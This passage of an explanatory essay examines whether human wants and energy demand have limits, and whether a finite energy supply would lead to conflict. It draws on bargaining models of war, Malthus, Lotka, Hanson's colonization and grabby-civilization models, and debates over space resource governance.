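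These surveys cannot show whether satisfaction has an upper bound. If satisfaction leveled off only at a much higher income, its growth would still look nearly logarithmic over the range studied. And because every answer scale has a top mark, people whose satisfaction kept growing would eventually have no higher answer to give.

### New kinds of wants

People may acquire new wants even after fully satisfying the ones they have. Millward-Hopkins and Steinberger's team regards needs as universal but says the things that satisfy them change. People have always needed to take part in the life of their community, but doing so now often requires a phone, a data network and long journeys, so the energy required to meet an old need can rise. The team describes its own list of things that satisfy needs as in many ways specific to our time.

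An endless series of new wants can fit within a finite energy supply if meeting each one takes, say, half as much power as the one before. Total power use grows without limit if every new want adds at least some fixed amount and people keep all their old wants. In practice, new wants often replace old ones, since a day has only 24 hours. Attention is also scarce, and more energy would not relieve that shortage. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, quotes the economist Herbert Simon's observation that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention".

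Limited time restricts how many things people can do at once, but not how much power each activity takes. By Chaisson's figure of 110 megawatts for a Boeing 747, each of 400 passengers uses 275 kilowatts during the flight. Interstellar travel would take far more energy. Accelerating a 100-kilogram person to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 4.5 × 10¹⁶ joules, without counting the spacecraft. An average person today would use that much in about 620,000 years. In just over a second, the Sun gives off enough energy to accelerate 10 billion people to that speed. A new want could therefore take enormous energy by present standards and still use only a small share of what a Dyson swarm around the Sun could collect, provided that people do not keep wanting more of it.

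In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers what people might want after technology has met their material needs. He imagines a world where machines do all useful work better than people can, so nobody has to strive for anything practical. He thinks life could still offer pleasure, rich experiences, activities people enjoy for their own sake, goals they adopt or set for one another, and ties to traditions and other people. Games and friendships do not obviously get better in proportion to the energy they use.

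He also considers why people might go on wanting money at very high incomes. They might want the longer lives and larger minds he had mentioned in "Astronomical Waste", have ambitious plans to help others, or want higher status. A larger mind might also enjoy things that a human brain cannot, and then want more of them.

### Wants that grow in proportion to resources

Bostrom distinguishes goals that modest resources can satisfy from goals that they cannot. Someone who wants to live comfortably for a thousand years on 10 kilowatts needs as much energy as the Sun gives off in about a trillionth of a second. Someone who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible can use any amount of energy. The second person may have simple tastes, because the want is about the world and not their own consumption.

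Total utilitarianism, the view that a future is better the more total well-being it contains, is the standard example. In an essay in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that on a view like this, the greatest achievable value is roughly proportional to the resources available. Doubling the resources would therefore always add about as much value as had already been achieved, and even an ideal civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible in the reachable universe.

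A bound on value does not necessarily prevent this. In the function x / (x + h), satisfaction is nearly proportional to x whenever x is much smaller than h. If h were 10⁵⁰ watts, all the starlight in the reachable universe (4 × 10⁴⁶ watts) would provide only 0.04% of the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a related point about views that put a limit on the value of the whole universe. If the universe already contains an amount B of good things and people add a much smaller amount x, the gain is approximately

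V(B + x) − V(B) ≈ V′(B) × x,

where V is total value and V′(B) is its slope at B. Each further unit is worth almost the same as the last. Wants therefore level off in practice only if the bound is low enough for people to approach it with the resources they can reach.

Many people find it hard to accept that value is proportional to resources because of what this implies about gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed, excellent society limited to the solar system with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future across the reachable universe and otherwise ends in extinction. On this view, the gamble is worth vastly more. They point out that people can hold this view and still believe it would be wrong to gamble. They also mention possible exceptions, such as a utilitarian who hoped to create infinite value and tried the most promising methods first, so that extra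 resources helped less and less.

Digital minds could get more from each joule than humans do. "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, discusses possible minds that would be far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. They might need fewer resources to run, think much faster, feel more intense pleasure, or have preferences that take few resources to satisfy.

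This efficiency reduces the energy that people with bounded wants need, but a total utilitarian's demand stays as high as before because each unused joule becomes a greater loss. Few people seem to want as many happy lives as possible above everything else, but one person who did could find a use for the entire supply.

### Limited wants and unlimited population

Total energy demand can grow without limit even if each person's demand is limited. If N people each want at most w watts, their total demand is at most N × w, which has a ceiling only if N has one. Suppose each person wants only 10 kilowatts and each couple wants only three children. Each generation would then be 1.5 times as large as the one before. With 30 years between generations, the population would need the Sun's whole output after about 2,200 years.

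Digital minds could reach that point much sooner, because copying software takes far less time than raising a child. If 8 billion minds each used a milliwatt, as in Bostrom's 2014 estimate, and their number doubled every year, they would need all of the Sun's light in about 65 years, even if no mind ever wanted more than its milliwatt. Building the collectors and computers fast enough might well be harder than copying the minds.

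Keynes expected people to solve the economic problem only if there was "no important increase in population", and the world's population has quadrupled since he wrote. But birth rates have fallen in most countries as people have become richer, which is the opposite of what an unlimited desire for children would produce. In 2024, the United Nations projected that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. After that, population growth would no longer add to energy demand.

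Those projections cover only this century and only humans. Demand could rise again if the groups that kept growing came to outnumber everyone else, or if people created digital minds that could copy themselves.

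## Whether finite energy leads to competition

If wants outgrow the energy supply, through richer tastes or a larger population, people face scarcity, meaning that not everyone can have all they want. People who draw on the same supply are also rivals, since a joule that one person uses is gone for everyone else. But scarcity and rivalry are not enough to cause conflict, in which people use up resources to gain at each other's expense.

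Rivalry becomes conflict only if the rivals can reach one another and at least one expects to do better by fighting than by accepting any division the others would agree to. Two households that buy electricity from the same power station are rivals for its output, but neither would gain by attacking the other.

People can divide a finite supply in several ways. They can sell it to whoever pays most, which is how power companies usually sell electricity. They can agree on fixed shares, as Egypt and Sudan did in 1959 when they divided the Nile's water, with 55.5 billion cubic metres a year for Egypt and 18.5 billion for Sudan. A single authority can ration it, as the British government rationed petrol during the Second World War. Or people can take it by force. These methods overlap. A market in energy works only if someone stops people from stealing it, and the shares in a treaty often reflect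 what each side could have won by fighting.

### Why both sides can gain by not fighting

War uses up part of what the two sides could have had, so both would be better off agreeing in advance on a division that reflects their chances of winning. The political scientist James Fearon built a simple model of this idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

Suppose two sides want an energy supply worth 100. The stronger side has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. If they fight, the stronger side can expect 60 − 10 = 50 and the weaker side 40 − 10 = 30. Both sides would therefore do better to accept any split that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70. That range is 20 wide because the fighting would lose the two sides 20 in total.

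The same splits would still be better for both sides than fighting no matter how much more energy they wanted, even if each wanted a thousand times the whole supply.

The model assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that they don't like gambling. The first assumption is reasonable for energy, which is much easier to divide than a throne. The second fails if there is too little for both sides to survive. If each side needs 60 units to stay alive, every split of 100 leaves at least one without enough, and that side has nothing to lose by fighting. A shortage of necessities is therefore far more dangerous than an inability to satisfy every want.

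Larger prizes could also make peace more fragile if the losses from war didn't grow with them. If each side would still lose 10 by fighting but the prize were worth a million, the acceptable splits would cover only 20 parts in a million, and a slight disagreement about the odds of winning could leave no split that both sides would accept. But rivals usually spend more when more is at stake. In the contest model used earlier for status, two equal rivals together spend half the value of the prize. For a prize of 100, each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 50 − 25 = 25. Both would therefore do better with any split that gives each of them between 25 and 75.

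### Why bargains fail

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If the stronger side puts its chance of winning at 80% and the weaker side puts its at 60%, they expect 70 and 50 from a war, and no split of 100 can give them both that much. They could share what they know to settle the disagreement, but Fearon points out that each has a reason to bluff.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and both know that the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war. Only the weaker side knows its own cost of war, which is equally likely to be 2 or 18. The weaker side will accept a demand for 62 whatever its cost, but it will accept a demand for 78 only if its cost is 18, and will otherwise fight. If war is worth 50 to the stronger side after its own costs, demanding 78 yields an average of 0.5 × 78 + 0.5 × 50 = 64. That is more than 62, so the stronger side demands 78 and accepts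 a 50% chance of war. Talking first would not help, because a weaker side with a cost of 18 would claim that its cost was 2.

Two sides that agree about everything may still fight if they cannot commit to keeping a bargain. Suppose the energy supply is worth 100 a century for ten centuries, fighting loses each side 10, and the stronger side's chance of winning will rise from 60% to 90% after the first century. If the weaker side fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390. If it waits, it can get at most all of the first century's energy, worth 100, plus whatever it can bargain for later. The stronger side could then expect 0.9 × 900 − 10 = 800 from a war over the remaining 900, so the weaker side could bargain for at most 100 of it. Waiting therefore gives the weaker side at most 200 in total, which is less than the 390 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks at once.

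A permanent 60–40 split would have given both sides more than the war did. But both sides knew that the stronger one would demand new terms as soon as it had grown. Fearon notes that in this kind of war, the weaker side fears the peace it would have to accept, rather than a later attack.

Energy is hard to bargain over because it is a source of bargaining power. A side that gets more of it can build more machines and weapons and then demand a larger share. Fearon describes a similar problem with territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of failed bargain to large, rapid shifts in power. Gradual shifts are less dangerous. According to Fearon, bargaining over strategic territory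 breaks down only when the sides cannot trade it in pieces small enough to change the odds of winning a war smoothly, and energy can be divided into very small amounts.

### Malthus and Lotka

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that shortages of necessities would keep returning because an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production grows by at most a fixed amount in the same time. After 225 years there would be 512 times as many people but at most ten times as much food. Hunger, disease, war or fewer births would have to keep the population within what the food could support. People who have barely enough to live on have nothing they can give up in a bargain, so Fearon's peaceful splits could disappear under these conditions.

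Malthus was wrong about the past two centuries. The world's population has grown more than eightfold since 1800, but people on average eat better than they did then, and birth rates have fallen. His argument that population outgrows the food supply would apply again if some group kept multiplying.

Natural selection is a reason to think some group might. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann wrote in 1886 that living things struggle for low entropy, which sunlight makes available. The mathematician Alfred Lotka later argued that organisms have an advantage if they capture and use energy faster and more effectively than their competitors (recounted in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*). He concluded that selection tends to increase "the total energy flux through the system" (quoted in *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*).

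Lotka's principle applies even if most people are content with what they have. Suppose a group that uses one millionth of the world's energy increases its use 1% a year faster than everyone else. The group would use as much energy as everyone else combined after ln(10⁶) / 0.01, or about 1,400 years.

Lotka limited his principle to cases where some available energy is still unused. Once all of it is in use, organisms can gain only by getting more out of each joule or by taking energy from others. Taking it from others can be wasteful. Trees in a dense forest put much of their energy into trunks whose main use is to lift their leaves out of each other's shade. If they all stayed short, they would collect about as much light with far less wood, but any tree that grew taller would then take light from its neighbors.

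It is less clear how far this applies to people. Selection works on traits that parents pass to their children, but a taste for using energy spreads mostly through culture, which can change within a generation. Unlike trees, people can also make and enforce agreements.

### Colonists selected for speed

Agreements would be hard to enforce on spacecraft travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. The economist Robin Hanson based a theory of space settlement on this point in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He assumes that colonies differ in what they value and that nobody enforces property rights in unsettled star systems, so whoever arrives first gets them.

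Suppose the colonists at the leading edge could stay there and still grow in number. Some could give up a little of that growth to travel faster. They would become the new leading edge, and others could then overtake them in the same way. The edge stops speeding up only when its colonists have no growth left to give up. By then, on average, only one of the ships a colony launches survives to found another colony, even if the colony launches a million.

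Hanson compares competition among colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. To move faster, colonists at the frontier use resources they could have put into building a lasting civilization, and any who fall behind hurry to catch up.

This outcome depends on many short journeys, because selection needs many generations. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, launchers around the Sun fire probes directly at distant galaxies, so there are very few generations. *Space races* makes this comparison and notes that such long-range settlement uses limited resources, though competition within a civilization might still lead it to other strategies. If a few hours of sunlight can power launches to hundreds of millions of galaxies, people who value something other than speed could also expand almost as fast as possible and keep nearly everything for other uses. Hanson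 acknowledges that his model doesn't explore coordination between colonies, or slower waves of settlers with different values.

In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He has since argued that they will probably be unable to prevent war and theft across the universe, and that this would waste energy even in peacetime. Computers and factories generally do more with each joule when they run slowly, but anyone who suddenly sped up could easily attack or rob slow beings. Everyone would therefore have to run fast enough to keep watch, and occasional wars would use up most of the energy within quick reach. He guesses that our descendants might achieve a billion times less than they could in a secure peace.

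He expects coordination to fail mostly because of the scale involved, so this is more a guess about politics than a result of the model. The point about speed is stronger. If nobody can rule out an attack, a finite supply runs down sooner, even if no attack comes.

### How far away other civilizations might be

Earth's descendants might also meet rivals from elsewhere. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilizations like ours from appearing there.

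The model has three parameters. The first is the number n of very unlikely "hard steps" that life must pass to reach an advanced stage. The chance of completing them all by time t grows as tⁿ, and the timing of events in Earth's history suggests an n of about 6. The second is how often grabby civilizations arise, estimated by treating today as a typical date for one to begin. The third is the speed at which they expand. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see huge altered regions in the sky. A civilization that expands at close to the speed of light arrives soon after its light does, so few observers see one before it arrives. We see no such regions, so the inferred speed is above half that of light.

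If advanced life has to pass through six hard evolutionary steps (n = 6), humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. Many stars will shine far longer than the Sun, so late arrivals should be much more common. Human earliness would make sense if grabby civilizations, which expand and take over the space they reach, fill the universe before the latecomers can evolve.

Hanson and colleagues estimate that such civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. They count about 70 million galaxies in a cube 3.26 billion light years across, so neighbouring civilizations would start roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light years apart. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) also puts the distance on the order of a billion light years,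 citing earlier work by Olson.

By the same count, the part of the universe within our reach contains about 38 billion galaxies, and one civilization's share would be between 1/1,300 and 1/380,000 of them. If its energy use grew by 0.75% a year, the civilization would reach its limit roughly 950 to 1,700 years sooner than if it didn't have to share.

These distances depend on the hard steps, which *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes, proposing that beings like humans were more likely to evolve than the model implies. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, does not rely on hard steps and assumes only that galaxies produce self-spreading machines at a constant rate after some starting date, and that the machines travel at a fixed speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would already have filled half the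 universe if they had arisen about once per million galaxies. At close to the speed of light, once per billion galaxies would be enough. Because none seem to have come here, Kipping treats the result as a tight limit on how common such machines can be.

Neither model predicts war. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations that meet would fight or keep peaceful borders.

### One authority for everyone

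Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI, as long as it could prevent any threat to its own rule and control matters such as taxes and territory. People under a singleton would still face scarcity and rivalry, but the singleton could enforce the permanent 60–40 split that the two sides in the earlier example could not enforce themselves. It could also forbid a race to the stars before anyone set off.

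The struggle to become the singleton might be the worst conflict. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that whoever starts a Dyson swarm first would probably gain a decisive advantage, and one reader agrees in a comment. Another question in the discussion is whether settling the solar system would add anything to a first mover's lead. It could if growth were fast enough. If collectors built more collectors and their number doubled every year, someone with a five-year head start would have 32 times as many as the next builder, which is the kind of rapid shift in power that makes bargains fail.

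A singleton would also have trouble governing across interstellar distances. An order would take about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so the centre would have to build its rules into the first probes and hope that the colonies kept them. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, discusses reaching a compromise before spreading out, while everyone can still negotiate and check each other's compliance.

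### Trade between different wants

Brian Tomasik (2013) argues that agents with different values can often expect more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. The gains are largest when one side's wants have a limit and the other's do not. In *Convergence and Compromise*, the research group Forethought imagines giving the Milky Way to people with fairly ordinary ideas of a good society and all the other reachable galaxies to total utilitarians, which would leave each group with almost everything it wanted.

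They might reach that division by trading. Suppose each group starts with half of every galaxy. The first group gives up its half of the distant galaxies, which it hardly cares about, for the other half of the Milky Way. Each group ends up with about twice as much of what it values, although the total energy hasn't changed.

Two groups that can both use unlimited resources usually gain much less from trade, because a galaxy used for one group's purpose can't be used for the other's. Forethought allows for exceptions in which the same resources serve both groups. For instance, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might build one society with plenty of each.

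Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes another exception. Suppose a million people have one unit of resources each. Each person most wants simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, but they all also value some shared good, only a thousandth as much per unit of resources. If they all spend their resources on self-simulations, each person gets one unit of value. If they all spend on the shared good instead, each person benefits from all million units and gets 1,000 units of value. This requires an enforceable agreement, because anyone who secretly switched back would gain one unit of value and lose only a thousandth.

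Even two groups with nothing to trade have a reason not to fight. In Fearon's model, each side can gain only at the other's expense, but a split of what they both want is still better for both than a war.

Threats could undo the benefits of bargaining. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. Forethought warns that if people carried out even a small share of such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good in the future, at least on views that give more weight to bad outcomes. It also expects superintelligent AI to make binding contracts possible, which would prevent broken bargains. But the same technology might let people commit to carrying out their threats.

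### Distance and defence

Long distances would keep the peace if they made attacking harder than defending. With the same prize of 100, suppose the stronger side's chance of winning is 50% if it attacks and 70% if its rival does. The stronger side can then expect 40 from attacking and the weaker side 20, so neither has a reason to attack if the stronger side's share is between 40 and 80, a range twice as wide as before. If striking first instead raises either side's original chance of winning by 15 percentage points, the stronger side can expect 65 from attacking and the weaker side 45. These add up to more than 100, so under any split at least one side would gain by attacking first.

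It is hard to say which case would apply between stars. A fleet sent to capture a Dyson swarm would have to cross light years of space, slow down and fight an enemy with a whole star's power. A weapon meant only to destroy the swarm would not need to slow down. Fired from ten light years away at 99% of the speed of light, it would arrive about five weeks after the light from its launch. But destroying a swarm would not in itself bring the attacker any energy, and the victim's colonies around other stars could strike back.

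The expansion of the universe will eventually end conflict between distant regions by carrying them out of each other's reach. This separation would also end trade between them and any attempt to enforce a common law. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) concerns the corresponding limit on contact within a single civilization. Neighbours within a group of galaxies held together by gravity would not be separated, so they could still come into conflict over the group's finite energy.

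### Who may use energy in space

Governments already disagree about who may own resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by any means, including use or occupation. It does not mention private property, as the Space Settlement Institute emphasizes in *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City on the Moon?* The institute wants governments to recognize settlers' land claims.

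Some countries have filled part of the gap with their own laws. In 2015 the United States gave American companies the right to extract resources in space, according to the Stimson Center, a think tank. The Brookings Register's *Capitalism and the cosmos is space a private asset?* (2025) reports that Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan also license such activity, while Russia and China defend space as common property. The major space powers did not support the Moon Agreement of 1979, an earlier attempt at shared rules.

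The Outer Space Treaty doesn't settle how to divide sunlight. Countries keep ownership of the objects they launch, so a country could put up any number of solar collectors without claiming territory. If the collectors blocked everyone else's sunlight, other governments could argue that this was appropriation by use, but nobody has tested that argument. Taking Mercury apart for materials would be much harder to reconcile with the treaty.

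People who want new rules disagree about where to start. Martinez and Johnson (2026), in *Is space a Global Common?*, argue that fewer countries now accept space as a commons, which makes the idea less useful for governing space. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) calls for defending the idea against companies and wealthy countries that want private ownership. Camille Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, compares two ways of sharing resources near the Earth. She tends to favour the first, which follows the rules for deep-sea mining. The second would give mining rights to states, on the model of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits.

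MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays for Forethought treat space governance as a way both to keep options open and to steer the long-term future. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that countries might agree most easily on matters that are not yet urgent, such as settlement beyond the solar system. Few governments have interests to defend there, and nobody knows who would gain most.

Even if countries negotiate a deal and avoid a fight, they might waste a good deal of resources preparing for one. *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce* (Francois and Polanco, 2026) argues that governments subsidize research that makes their companies better able to seize resources in space, because this helps the governments get better terms in a treaty that outlaws such seizures. This fits Fearon's model, in which the acceptable splits shift towards whoever would be more likely to win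 a fight.

An early agreement could also fix shares permanently. If every party's holdings grow at the same rate, whoever starts with half will always have half. People who come later, including any digital minds, would have no say. The division of the Nile left out Ethiopia, where most of the water comes from, and Ethiopia has since built a huge dam on the river over Egypt's objections. MacAskill's proposals for keeping options open include explicitly temporary commitments, which would give latecomers a chance to have a say. But whoever had gained the most power under such an agreement would have the least reason to accept a smaller share when it expired.
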